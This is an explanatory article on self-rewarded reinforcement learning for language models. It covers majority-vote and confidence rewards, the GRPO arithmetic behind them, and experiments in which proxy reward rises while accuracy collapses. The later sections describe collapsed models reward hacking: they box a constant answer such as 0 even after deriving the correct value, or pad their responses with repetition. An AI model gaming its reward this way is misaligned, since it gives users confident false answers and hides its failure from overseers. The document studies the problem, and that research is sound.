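# Reward collapse and reinforced confident error in self-rewarded training

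## How a model is trained on its own agreement or confidence

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws one. Developers first train the model to predict text, then often train it further with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, receives a numerical reward for each result, and is adjusted to make higher-reward outputs more likely. In mathematics and programming, the reward has usually come from checking the result against a known answer or a set of tests. Since 2025, a number of research groups have instead used self-rewarded training, which supplies no correct answers and rewards the model for agreeing with itself across several attempts or for being confident in what it writes. Accuracy often rises at first, but over longer runs it usually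 falls while the self-assigned reward keeps rising, and the model ends up giving wrong answers with high confidence.

A reward that needs only the model's own output is appealing partly because human supervision is expensive, and partly because it won't always be available. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* that experts have to write and check reference answers in mathematics, and that someone has to build test suites for code. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* that superhuman performance will require training on problems that people cannot solve, where nobody can grade the attempts. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) call this the supervision bottleneck in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which are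 rewards that a program can check.)

### Training with reference answers

Self-rewarded training changes only one part of the usual method, which works as follows. For each problem $x$, the model samples a group of $G$ responses, each with some reasoning and a final answer. A simple program compares each final answer with the reference answer and assigns a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The training step then raises the probability of responses that scored above the group's average and lowers the probability of those that scored below it. Researchers call the model a policy, written $\pi_\theta$, when they treat it as a probability distribution over responses with parameters $\theta$.

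The most common version is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath paper of 2024. GRPO turns the reward $r_i$ of response $i$ into an advantage by subtracting the group's average reward, $\bar{r}$, and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, $\sigma_r$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

The update raises the probability of every token in response $i$ if $A_i$ is positive and lowers it if $A_i$ is negative, in proportion to the size of $A_i$. A sound step and a lucky guess in the same response get the same push. GRPO also limits how far one update can move the policy, and it subtracts a penalty for drifting from the original model. The penalty uses the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from the original's. In practice the penalty is light. Zhao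 and colleagues give it a weight of 0.005, and Shafayat and colleagues 0.001.

### The majority-vote reward

Now take the reference answer away. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL* (short for test-time reinforcement learning), and Shafayat and colleagues, working at about the same time, put a vote in its place. The model answers the problem many times and a program counts the final answers. The most frequent one becomes the pseudo-label $\hat{a}$, the answer that training treats as correct:

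$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{j=1}^{G} \mathbf{1}[\text{answer}(y_j) = a], \qquad r_i = \mathbf{1}[\text{answer}(y_i) = \hat{a}]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The name is slightly imprecise, since the winning answer needs only more votes than any other answer, not more than half. The rest of the procedure is unchanged.

Suppose that the model answers a problem eight times, and that five responses end in 12 and three in 15. The pseudo-label is 12. The mean reward is 5/8, or 0.625, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.625 \times 0.375} \approx 0.484$. Each response ending in 12 therefore has an advantage of $(1 - 0.625)/0.484 \approx +0.77$, and each response ending in 15 has $(0 - 0.625)/0.484 \approx -1.29$. (These figures use the population formula for the standard deviation. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on policy optimization,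 lists the choice of formula among the things that affect the estimate; the sample formula would give +0.72 and −1.21.)

The true answer does not enter this calculation anywhere. With reference answers, the same eight responses would lead to quite different updates depending on the truth:

| True answer | Advantages with reference answers | Advantages with the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | "12": +0.77, "15": −1.29 | "12": +0.77, "15": −1.29 |
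| 15 | "12": −0.77, "15": +1.29 | "12": +0.77, "15": −1.29 |
| Neither | "12": 0, "15": 0 | "12": +0.77, "15": −1.29 |

If the correct answer is 12, the majority vote gives the same rewards as the reference answer. If it is 15, the vote wrongly makes 12 more likely and 15 less likely. If none of the eight answers is correct, training on the reference answer doesn't change the probabilities, because all eight rewards are equal, but training on the majority vote still makes 12 more likely.

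Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all responses score alike. With a vote of seven to one, the standard deviation drops to 0.33, and the dissenting response has an advantage of −2.65, even if it is the only correct one. Once all eight agree, every advantage is zero and the group has no further effect.

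A wrong pseudo-label does not make every reward in the group wrong. A response with a different wrong answer still gets 0, as it would if it were graded against the reference answer. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". They tracked a 7-billion-parameter model on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for school students, and found that only 37% of the initial pseudo-labels were correct but 92% of the rewards were. The model's wrong answers were widely scattered, and its most frequent answer made up just 16.6% of its responses. This helps explain why voting can work despite bad labels, but the 92% figure counts every response equally, regardless of how strongly each one affects training. If one response in six matches a wrong pseudo-label, its advantage is about +2.2, against −0.45 for each of the other five, so training still reinforces the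 wrong answer.

### Certainty rewards

Voting needs a final answer that a program can extract and compare, and many tasks, such as writing code, do not produce one. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) loosens this requirement by grouping responses by meaning and rewarding each response for the size of its group. Certainty rewards do not need such an answer, because they are computed directly from the token probabilities. In what follows, $p_t$ is the model's distribution over its vocabulary $V$ at step $t$ of a response $y$, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response. Most of the literature uses one of three certainty rewards.

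**Token entropy.** Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and the reward is its negative, averaged over the response:

$$r = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} H(p_t), \qquad H(p_t) = -\sum_{j \in V} p_t(j)\log p_t(j)$$

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) both used this reward. The method in the second paper is called RENT.

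**Sequence probability.** This reward looks only at the tokens that the model actually wrote, and is higher when the model considered them likely:

$$r = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p_t(y_t)$$

Agarwal and colleagues, who proposed it as a second option, did not divide by length in either formula. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) added this division to the sequence-probability reward. Without it, each additional token can only lower the total, which gives short responses an advantage unrelated to their quality.

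**Self-certainty.** Zhao and colleagues used the KL divergence between the uniform distribution $U$, which gives every token the same probability, and the model's own distribution. They named the resulting method Intuitor:

$$r = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \text{KL}(U \,\|\, p_t) = -\frac{1}{|y|\,|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\sum_{j \in V}\log\big(|V|\,p_t(j)\big)$$

A toy vocabulary of two tokens shows how the measures differ. When the tokens' probabilities are 50/50, entropy is 0.69 and self-certainty is 0. At 99/1, entropy is 0.06 and self-certainty is 1.6. At 99.99/0.01, entropy is 0.001, close to its minimum of 0, while self-certainty is 3.9 and has no upper limit. Zhao and colleagues chose self-certainty partly because earlier work had found it less biased toward long responses than entropy. They substitute it for $r_i$ in the GRPO formula, so the model learns to favor its responses with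 the highest self-certainty.

### The assumption behind the rewards

All of these rewards assume that confidence goes with correctness. The intuition, according to Agarwal and colleagues, is that a reasonably capable model is more often right when it is confident. There is good evidence for this in the case of voting. In *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning*, Jang, Jang and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen family, on the hardest level of MATH, a standard set of competition problems. Without additional training, its accuracy was 45.4% when it answered once, taking the most likely token at each step, and 54.6% when it took the most common of eight sampled answers.

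That holds on average, so a model can still make many confident mistakes on particular problems. It also depends on the task. Agarwal and colleagues found that entropy minimization did not improve predictions of individual people's values, a task where confidence is a poor guide to quality. Jang and colleagues found that high-confidence answers often came from faulty reasoning, even when the answers were right. They add that training on reference answers has the same flaw, because it also scores only the final answer.

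It is still unsettled how far the assumption can be trusted on a given problem. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) says the field lacks a formal framework for when self-generated pseudo-labels are reliable.

### How researchers measure the results

Most experiments report pass@1, the chance that one sampled answer is correct. Zuo and colleagues, for instance, estimate it as the share of correct answers among 16 responses per question. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is correct. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a pass@1 of 0.10 but a pass@8 of about 0.57, if the samples are independent. Training can therefore raise pass@1 without teaching the model to solve anything new, by making it more reliably produce answers it already reached occasionally. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work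 that found this pattern even when models were trained with reference answers.

Two other measures concern confidence. Policy entropy is the token entropy above, averaged over many responses and problems, and a value near zero means the model is almost deterministic. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives with 70% confidence, about 70% are correct. With voting, an answer's confidence is usually its share of the vote, so the answer 12 in the example above has a confidence of 0.625.

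### Earlier work on classifiers

The ideas are older than language models. In 2004 Yves Grandvalet and Yoshua Bengio trained classifiers partly by minimizing the entropy of their predictions on unlabeled examples. In 2013 Dong-Hyun Lee proposed pseudo-labels, which treat a classifier's most confident guess as the true class. Both techniques come from a principle called low-density separation, according to He and colleagues. Under this principle, the boundary between two classes should run through regions with few examples, so a classifier should be confident about most examples.

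Both techniques had known weaknesses. A classifier that learns from its own wrong guess becomes more confident in that guess, which researchers call confirmation bias. The easiest way to bring entropy to zero is to put every example in the same class. In the original semi-supervised setting, labeled examples in the training mix worked against both problems, but self-rewarded training has none.

According to *Entropy Regularization* (2026), reinforcement learning practitioners usually add a bonus for high entropy so that the policy keeps exploring. A certainty reward instead favors low entropy, which discourages exploration.

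The first self-training methods for language models used ordinary fine-tuning. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Jiaxin Huang and colleagues (2022) had a model generate many solutions to each question, kept those that matched the majority answer, and fine-tuned the model on them. Such methods typically ran for one or a few rounds, as Shafayat and colleagues note, and the pseudo-labels stayed fixed within each round. This naturally limits the result to the accuracy of the original model's majority vote. Reinforcement learning recomputes the majority vote at every step, so the labels can improve or get worse as the model changes.

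### The methods of spring 2025

In April and May 2025, several groups reported that the loop worked surprisingly well. The table gives a headline result, in percent correct, from four of the founding papers.

| Source | Reward | Model and test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuo and colleagues | Majority vote | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2024 | 12.9 | 40.2 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Self-certainty | Qwen2.5-3B, MATH500 | 54.4 | 61.2 |
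| Agarwal and colleagues | Token entropy | 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, average of five mathematics tests | 24.9 | 42.9 |
| *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* | Size of the group of responses with the same meaning | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics benchmarks | 33.7 | 51.6 |

In the papers that compare these methods with reference-answer training, the gap is small. Zhao and colleagues' model reached 63.6% on MATH500 (500 problems from the MATH set) both with GRPO on correct answers and with GRPO on voted answers. On programming, which none of these runs had trained on, Intuitor scored 15.3% on the LiveCodeBench test, compared with 8.5% for GRPO with correct answers and 9.3% before training. Agarwal and colleagues measured 42.1% for GRPO and 43.9% for RLOO, a closely related method, both with labeled problems.

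Zuo and colleagues made the strongest claims. They trained on the test questions without the answers, using 64 responses per question for the majority vote. On one set of competition problems, their smallest model's average accuracy after training was more than 20 points higher than its majority-vote accuracy before training. So the loop can exceed the ceiling of one-round self-training.

It is less clear what these gains consist of. Zhang and colleagues trained several Qwen base models with the three certainty rewards above. They attributed the early rise in accuracy mainly to better instruction-following and found that reasoning ability improved only a little. Results from Zuo and colleagues, who trained their smallest model separately on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500, probably support this. Accuracy started at similar levels, 25.9% on the easiest problems and 22.3% on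 the hardest, but training raised it to 71.2% on the easiest and only 39.2% on the hardest. The average response on the easiest problems also shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. Given how long its initial responses were, the model may well have already known how to solve many of the easy problems it failed, and self-rewarded training seems to bring out that kind of ability most readily. Zuo and colleagues conclude that the method fails when the model lacks sufficient prior knowledge.

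Early results also suggested that the length of training matters. Agarwal and colleagues stopped all their reinforcement learning runs early using a validation set, so their figures come from a selected point in training. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) reports meaningful gains after as few as ten steps on a single unlabeled problem, but warns that reducing entropy further may harm reasoning. Shafayat and colleagues saw accuracy peak and then fall on the hardest of their three training sets. By October 2026, *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) had asked whether maximizing Intuitor's reward leads to sustained improvement at all.

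## Long training runs in which reward rises and accuracy falls

To find out what follows the early gains, Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics, on three problem sets. They trained it twice on each set, once with the majority-vote reward and once with reference answers. The sets were MATH-12K, which contains 12,000 problems from the MATH set; the AIME papers from 1983 to 2023; and DAPO, a harder collection of competition problems. The model wrote 32 responses to each problem. During training, the researchers tested it on problems outside the training sets, taken from the 2024 and 2025 AIME papers and the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC).

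On MATH-12K, voting produced about the same gains as reference answers. On the old AIME papers, it did as well or better over ten epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training problems). The DAPO run started the same way, but accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then fell on all three tests, while the model trained on reference answers kept improving. As accuracy fell, the proxy reward jumped to near its maximum and the KL divergence from the original model rose sharply. By step 1,200, the model gave the same final answer to every problem.

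The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3-14B-Base, a general model twice the size. The model stayed stable on MATH-12K, gave mixed results on the AIME papers and collapsed on DAPO.

For each model, the reward rule was the same on all three problem sets, so the rule alone cannot explain why only some runs collapsed. Shafayat and colleagues suspect that the difficulty of the problems explains it. On hard problems, making its answers agree may be an easier way for a model to raise its reward than solving them.

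A revised version of their paper adds synthetic tasks and finds that the model at first gets better both at solving problems and at supplying feedback for the next round of training, which drives further improvement. The collapse that follows is sudden and complete. Improvement in pseudo-labels early in a run therefore does not guarantee good ones later.

### Which curves show the divergence

A researcher cannot detect a collapse from the proxy reward alone, because the reward rises whether the model converges on right or wrong answers. Suppose a model answers a problem eight times and gives 12 three times, 15 twice, and three other answers once each, so the pseudo-label is 12. Later in training, all eight answers are 12. The table shows what a researcher would record at each stage, depending on the true answer.

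| Stage | True answer | Majority-vote reward | Accuracy | Reward accuracy | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 12 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 1 | 1 |
| Early | 15 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Late | 12 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Late | 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The majority-vote reward climbs from 0.375 to 1 in both cases. There is a general reason for this. Let $s(a)$ be the share of responses that end in answer $a$, and let $a^*$ be the true answer. Then, on any problem,

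$$\text{accuracy} = s(a^*) \;\le\; \max_a s(a) = \text{average majority-vote reward}$$

Accuracy cannot exceed the reward, so a low reward guarantees low accuracy. But over a set of problems, a reward of 1 is compatible with any accuracy from 0 to 1. Certainty rewards do not set even an upper limit on accuracy, because they ignore the final answer.

He and colleagues therefore log the proxy reward alongside several curves that use the true answers. One is the reward that the same responses would have earned from the reference answer, which is the model's accuracy on its training problems. Another is label accuracy, which they define for certainty rewards, which involve no vote, as the accuracy of the highest-reward response to each problem. They also track reward accuracy, the share of responses whose proxy reward equals the reward from the reference answer.

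Reward accuracy can fall even if no pseudo-label changes. If the pseudo-label $\hat{a}$ is right, every reward is right. If it is wrong, the rewards are wrong for responses that match either the pseudo-label or the true answer $a^*$, so reward accuracy is $1 - s(\hat{a}) - s(a^*)$, where $s(a)$ is the share of responses that give answer $a$. This number is high at first because the wrong answers are scattered, and it falls as the vote becomes unanimous. In the AIME run by Zuo and colleagues, unanimity on the initial pseudo-labels would have cut reward accuracy from 92% to 37%. A fall in label accuracy, or in accuracy on separate test problems, is better evidence that the model is getting worse.

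To compare models, He and colleagues place the collapse at the step where reward accuracy drops below 1%. By then, fewer than 1% of the pseudo-labels are correct, because reward accuracy can't be lower than label accuracy.

All of these checks require reference answers. Researchers can log metrics such as policy entropy, response length and KL divergence without them, but these are harder to interpret. When Shafayat and colleagues' model collapsed on DAPO, entropy rose sharply because the model surrounded its fixed answer with random tokens. In He and colleagues' majority-vote runs, entropy fell, and faster than with reference answers, so the same reward can evidently push entropy either way. Shafayat and colleagues also saw a jump in KL divergence, which is a clearer signal, but it came when accuracy was already falling.

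### Five rewards and four settings

He et al. tested whether the DAPO collapse was specific to one reward or due to badly chosen settings. They trained a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on the roughly 17,000 problems in DAPO-17k. Each training step used 64 problems with eight responses to each, so an epoch took about 270 steps. They tested the model on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, averaging over 32 solutions per problem.

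The model trained with the majority-vote reward at first matched or beat the model trained with reference answers on all three tests. The proxy reward then kept rising while reward accuracy and test accuracy fell.

The researchers compared majority voting with four certainty rewards, tuning the settings separately for each. The four were self-certainty, token entropy, sequence probability averaged over tokens, and the probability of the whole response, which is the product of its token probabilities. Majority voting and self-certainty declined most slowly, and neither collapsed within the first epoch. The other three failed sooner, and responses became either very short or repetitive.

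He and colleagues then varied four settings one at a time: the number of problems in each update, the number of responses per problem, the penalty for drifting from the original model, and the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens. The results for majority voting were as follows.

| Setting | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Problems per update | 1 | Collapse within 20 steps |
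| | 64 | Most stable |
| Responses per problem | 32 | Collapse within 180 steps |
| | 16 | Collapse within 220 steps |
| | 8 or 4 | No collapse in the first epoch |
| KL penalty | Weight of 0.005 | Collapse about 40 steps later, with noisier training |
| Temperature | 0.6 or 0.8 | Unstable label accuracy |
| | 1.0 | Steady early gains, later decline |
| | 1.2 | Stable for longer, but lower peak accuracy |

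Sampling more responses per problem does not postpone the collapse, even though a vote among 32 responses is more reliable than a vote among eight. He et al. explain that the larger vote also strengthens the push toward the winning answer, which speeds up convergence.

The paper attributes the effect of small updates to stale rewards. The model votes once on a batch of 64 problems, and if it then updates on one problem at a time, it is soon learning from the votes of an earlier version of itself. The effect may also have a simpler cause, the larger number of updates. With one problem per update, each step contains 64 updates, so 20 steps contain 1,280. With 64 problems per update, a whole epoch contains only about 270.

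The KL penalty barely helped. The reward and the penalty pushed the model in opposite directions, and training oscillated between increasing the reward and reducing the penalty.

For most of the certainty rewards, using more responses per problem made collapse happen earlier, and so did making smaller updates. The rewards differed mainly in how they responded to temperature. Raising it to 1.2 clearly delayed collapse for both entropy-type rewards and for whole-response probability, while self-certainty did better at 1.0.

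Finally, He and colleagues combined the most stable settings and trained for longer. The model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four epochs. This is the best evidence that tuning delays collapse but does not prevent it.

It is weaker evidence for another of their conclusions, that the timing of the collapse depends on the starting model "rather than engineering choices". In their sweep, one setting moved the collapse to within 20 steps. They do show that the order in which different models collapse stays fairly stable when the settings change. The starting model and the settings both seem to affect the timing.

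### Replications

Other groups have seen the same pattern, often while testing a remedy for it. In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared their method with majority voting, an entropy reward and self-certainty. They trained Qwen models and Meta's Llama models on either 7,500 MATH problems or DAPO-14k, the English part of DAPO, and tracked accuracy on 5,000 held-out MATH problems. All three existing rewards collapsed on both training sets.

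This differs from Shafayat and colleagues' result on MATH, where voting stayed stable. The two experiments used different models, so it isn't clear what caused the difference.

The scores on MATH500, in percent correct, show what the instability costs:

| Model | Training set | Before | Reference answers | Majority vote | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | MATH | 72.4 | 82.6 | 79.8 | 80.2 |
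| | DAPO-14k | 72.4 | 86.6 | 78.6 | 82.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | MATH | 71.2 | 78.6 | 77.4 | 71.6 |
| | DAPO-14k | 71.2 | 83.6 | 73.4 | 68.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | MATH | 39.2 | 47.0 | 46.8 | 43.4 |
| | DAPO-14k | 39.2 | 49.4 | 42.8 | 42.4 |

All three models scored higher after training on DAPO-14k, the harder dataset, than after training on MATH when the reward came from reference answers, but lower when it came from majority voting. The gap between the two methods grew from 2.8 to 8.0 points for the 8-billion-parameter model, from 1.2 to 10.2 for the 4-billion-parameter model, and from 0.2 to 6.6 for Llama. The scores are well above zero even though the validation curves collapse, so they presumably come from checkpoints saved before the worst of the fall.

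A milder version of the divergence appears when the model trains on the questions it is tested on. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024 and tracked the majority share, the fraction of responses that agree with the pseudo-label. The majority share rose much faster when rewards came from voting than when they came from reference answers. Accuracy stopped improving soon after the share reached its upper limit at around step 125.

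Accuracy leveled off here rather than falling. The model ended at 22.1%, up from 7.5% before training. A model trained with reference answers reached 62.7%, but it had trained on the answers to its own test, so the comparison is not a fair one. Yang and colleagues also dispute the favorable view of lucky hits, which are correct rewards that come from wrong pseudo-labels. They argue that the pressure toward consistent answers that produces these hits makes the model converge too quickly and limits what it can learn.

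There is less evidence outside mathematics. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports a majority-vote run on science questions with Qwen2.5-3B. Accuracy rose at first, then collapsed after 500 steps as the model converged toward a single output. Shafayat and colleagues' larger model peaked on DAPO at a similar step count, but step counts from different experiments are only loosely comparable. For instance, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues used twice as many problems per step as He and colleagues and three times the learning rate.

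### Whether collapse is inevitable

He et al. call eventual collapse inevitable, and Shafayat et al. argue the same, starting from the objective. Majority voting rewards agreement, so a model that gives one fixed answer to every problem earns the highest possible reward. But so does a model that always answers every problem correctly, or one that always gives the same answer to a given problem. The objective therefore does not favor the degenerate solution over the correct one. Shafayat et al. add that training drifts toward the degenerate solution when it is simpler than solving the task. This is plausible, but it is a claim about learning and does not follow from the reward alone.

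*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) reports a collapse in its own majority-vote runs and also proves that the majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1. He et al. prove a similar result, assuming that the winning answer to a problem never changes.

Both proofs are about one problem at a time, and neither implies that accuracy must fall. If the model settled on the answer that first won the vote on each problem, it would end up as accurate as the original model's majority vote, which is usually more accurate than a single response. Accuracy would then plateau, as Yang and colleagues observed. For accuracy to fall below its starting point, the majority answer must change from right to wrong on some problems. In a run where label accuracy falls below 1%, this must have happened on nearly all the problems that the vote originally got right, so the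 assumption in He and colleagues' proof no longer holds. The most likely explanation is that training on some problems changes the model's answers to others, an effect that neither proof includes.

The case for inevitability therefore rests mainly on experiments, and some of those did not end in collapse.

The stability of self-certainty as a reward seems to depend on the setup. In He and colleagues' sweep, it held steady across different update sizes and numbers of responses but produced little improvement. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* found that it collapsed in every setting tested, and in Zhang, Zhu and colleagues' experiments it left the 4-billion-parameter model less accurate on MATH500 than before training.

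Whether self-rewarded training fails may depend partly on the starting model. In the same weak-supervision study, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved under majority voting on both mathematics and science, where the other models failed. He et al. found that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model kept its reward accuracy above 0.8 throughout training if it had first learned from worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. But specialization in mathematics does not reliably prevent collapse, since the model that collapsed on DAPO in Shafayat et al.'s experiment was also a Qwen2.5-Math model.

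Shafayat and colleagues trained on the easiest third of DAPO for three epochs, to match the amount of training in one pass through the full set. Neither Qwen2.5-Math-7B nor Qwen3-14B-Base collapsed, and accuracy reached about the same level as training with reference answers on all of DAPO. Selecting the easy problems does not require reference answers, because choosing the problems with the largest majority share worked as well as choosing those the model most often got right. The proxy reward rose quickly and settled at around 0.9, where most responses already agree and the model has little left to learn from. Shafayat and colleagues acknowledge that longer training could still cause a collapse. Training on a few dozen problems also avoids collapse.

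In ordinary majority-vote training, the labels come from majority votes over the answers of the model being trained. Shafayat and colleagues instead used the original model's votes to label all the problems in advance, and kept those labels fixed. Training became much more stable, with accuracy comparable to that of ordinary voting. In their setting, then, refreshing the labels at every step added instability without much benefit.

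Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tried a compromise, in which a slowly changing copy of the model, the teacher, casts the votes. After each step, the teacher's parameters become a weighted average of their old values and the current model's:

$$\theta_{\text{teacher}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{model}}$$

The weight $\alpha$ on the teacher's old parameters rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 during training. At 0.99, the contribution of the old parameters halves in about 69 steps. At 0.9999 that takes almost 7,000 steps, so the teacher is practically frozen by the end. This method stayed stable on both MATH and DAPO-14k. After training on DAPO-14k, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 77.8% on MATH500, compared with 73.4% for ordinary voting and 83.6% for reference answers. The teacher's early updates seem to matter, because the 8-billion-parameter model scored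 78.0% with a completely frozen teacher and 80.6% with an updated one.

The same researchers also had the model vote on a reworded version of each question and used the result as the label for the original, and vice versa. Training was stable on MATH but collapsed on DAPO-14k. The current model still casts all the votes in this variant, so the collapse suggests that separating the voter from the learner improves stability more than varying the question does.

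*RESTRAIN* uses another form of self-assessment. It derives reward only from the model's own answers, but penalizes overconfident responses and problems on which those answers are inconsistent. It reports that models with 4 and 8 billion parameters improved continually, including a relative gain of up to 140.7% in pass@1 on an AIME test.

He and colleagues also had models check their own solutions to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Given a prompt that listed the rules, the model judged whether its expression satisfied them. At around step 200, reward accuracy dropped as the model began to exploit its own checker, but reward accuracy then recovered and stayed above 0.5, while true accuracy kept rising. Checking a Countdown solution is much easier than finding one, so this result may not carry over to tasks where judging an answer is as hard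 as producing it.

These results suggest that on large, difficult problem sets, training usually collapses when the current model keeps supplying its own labels or confidence scores. They do not show that every form of self-rewarded training must collapse, but even the stable methods have had limited tests. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues' DAPO-14k curves cover roughly 300 steps, whereas He and colleagues' most stable majority-vote run lasted until around step 1,000. A method that looks stable at step 300 might just be collapsing more slowly.

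*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* found another plateau when it trained models on Knights and Knaves, logic puzzles in which the solver has to work out who is lying. Self-training consistently improved on the original model but leveled off before matching training with correct answers. The gap nearly closed for a 12-billion-parameter model from Google's Gemma family that criticized and revised its answers over several turns. These models trained offline, so their labels stayed fixed within each round.

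It is also uncertain how the results extend to larger models. Most of the reinforcement learning runs used models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, and the largest, at 14 billion, collapsed on DAPO like the smaller ones. Within the model families that He and colleagues compared, the larger models collapsed sooner, so there is no sign that size alone protects against collapse. In October 2026, *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* still described the question of when training without labels works as unsettled.

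## The outputs of collapsed models

After 1,200 steps of majority-vote training on DAPO, Shafayat and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model no longer attempted the problems. Asked how many perfect squares below 2,023 are divisible by 5 (the correct answer is 8), the original model began by working out which numbers to count, while the collapsed model wrote only the word "espionage", a dash and a final answer of 1. The collapsed model gave the same final answer to two other problems, once next to the words "drained", "Zac" and "MemoryStream" and once after a row of slashes.

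In these experiments, the model has to format its final answer in a box so that the grading program can find it. Shafayat and colleagues leave a response out of the vote if the program cannot find an answer in it. The majority-vote reward therefore depends only on the box, which was the only part of a collapsed model's response that still made sense.

Other collapsed models still wrote out their reasoning before answering. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* prints two responses that Qwen2.5-3B wrote at step 846 of majority-vote training on science questions. One question asks how to prepare a sucrose solution of a given concentration with 100 grams of water. The model multiplies 0.2 moles by 342 grams per mole and correctly gets 68.4 grams, but gives 0 as its final answer. The other question asks for the top speed of a wheel driven by a torque $\tau_0$ against friction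 equal to $k$ times its speed. The model correctly derives $\tau_0/k$, but again answers 0. Both responses earned the full reward of 1.0 because every response in the vote answered 0.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues found the same thing in mathematics. Their test problem asks for the sum of the numerator and denominator of a continued fraction that simplifies to 109/33. The model trained by majority vote works through the fraction, adds 109 and 33 to get 142, and concludes in the next sentence that the value is 0. A reader can spot the error without the reference answer because the boxed answer contradicts the line above it, but the grading program does not check that line.

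Examples like these show what form the exploit takes, but not how common it is. The three papers print only a handful of responses, presumably chosen for clarity. Shafayat and colleagues report that their model gave the same answer to all prompts, and the near-zero accuracy of collapsed models fits that, but neither is a count of responses with the constant answer. A response from step 846 or step 1,200 also can't show when the model began giving that answer. It may have started boxing 0 on a few problems hundreds of steps earlier. To date the change, a researcher would have to save responses throughout the run and count how many end in the constant answer.

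### Why a constant answer earns full reward

The majority-vote reward is at its maximum whenever all the responses to a problem agree, so a model that always gives 0 as its boxed answer gets the same reward as one that solves every problem. Unlike solving the problems, always answering 0 requires no information from them.

The reward also makes the constant answer hard to unlearn. If one response to the sucrose question ends in the correct answer, 68.4, and the rest end in 0, the pseudo-label is still 0, and the update makes 68.4 rarer. Once all the responses agree, only the penalty for drifting from the original model moves the model away from the constant answer.

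Full agreement among a model's answers to the same problem does no harm by itself if the agreed answer differs from problem to problem. Shafayat and colleagues also trained a model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. By the end, it gave the same answer on every attempt at nearly every problem, yet its accuracy stayed high. A researcher could distinguish this outcome from collapse without reference answers by counting the different final answers the model gives across the whole problem set, because varied problems should not all have the same answer.

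### Short responses and repetition

Certainty rewards ignore the box, so the model has no reason to settle on one final answer. The exploits involve the length and wording of the response instead. In their comparison of five rewards, He and colleagues describe three patterns of failure:

- **Length collapse.** With whole-response probability as the reward, responses became overly brief.
- **Repetition collapse.** With either token entropy or sequence probability averaged over tokens, the model padded its responses with repeated text.
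- **Gradual degradation.** With majority voting or self-certainty, accuracy declined more slowly.

The table compares three responses to the same problem to show where the first two patterns come from. For simplicity, the model chooses between only two tokens at each step. The first response is a five-token guess with a probability of 0.6 per token. The second is a 50-token solution with a probability of 0.9 per token. The third is the same solution followed by 450 tokens of repeated text, each with a probability of 0.999. In every column, a higher number means a higher reward.

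| Response | Whole-response probability | Average log-probability | Negative average entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short guess | 0.078 | −0.51 | −0.67 | 0.02 |
| Solution | 0.005 | −0.11 | −0.33 | 0.51 |
| Solution plus repetition | 0.003 | −0.01 | −0.04 | 2.54 |

Each additional token multiplies the probability of the whole response by a number below 1, so the short guess gets about 15 times the reward of the longer solution, even though the model assigns a much lower probability to each token in the guess.

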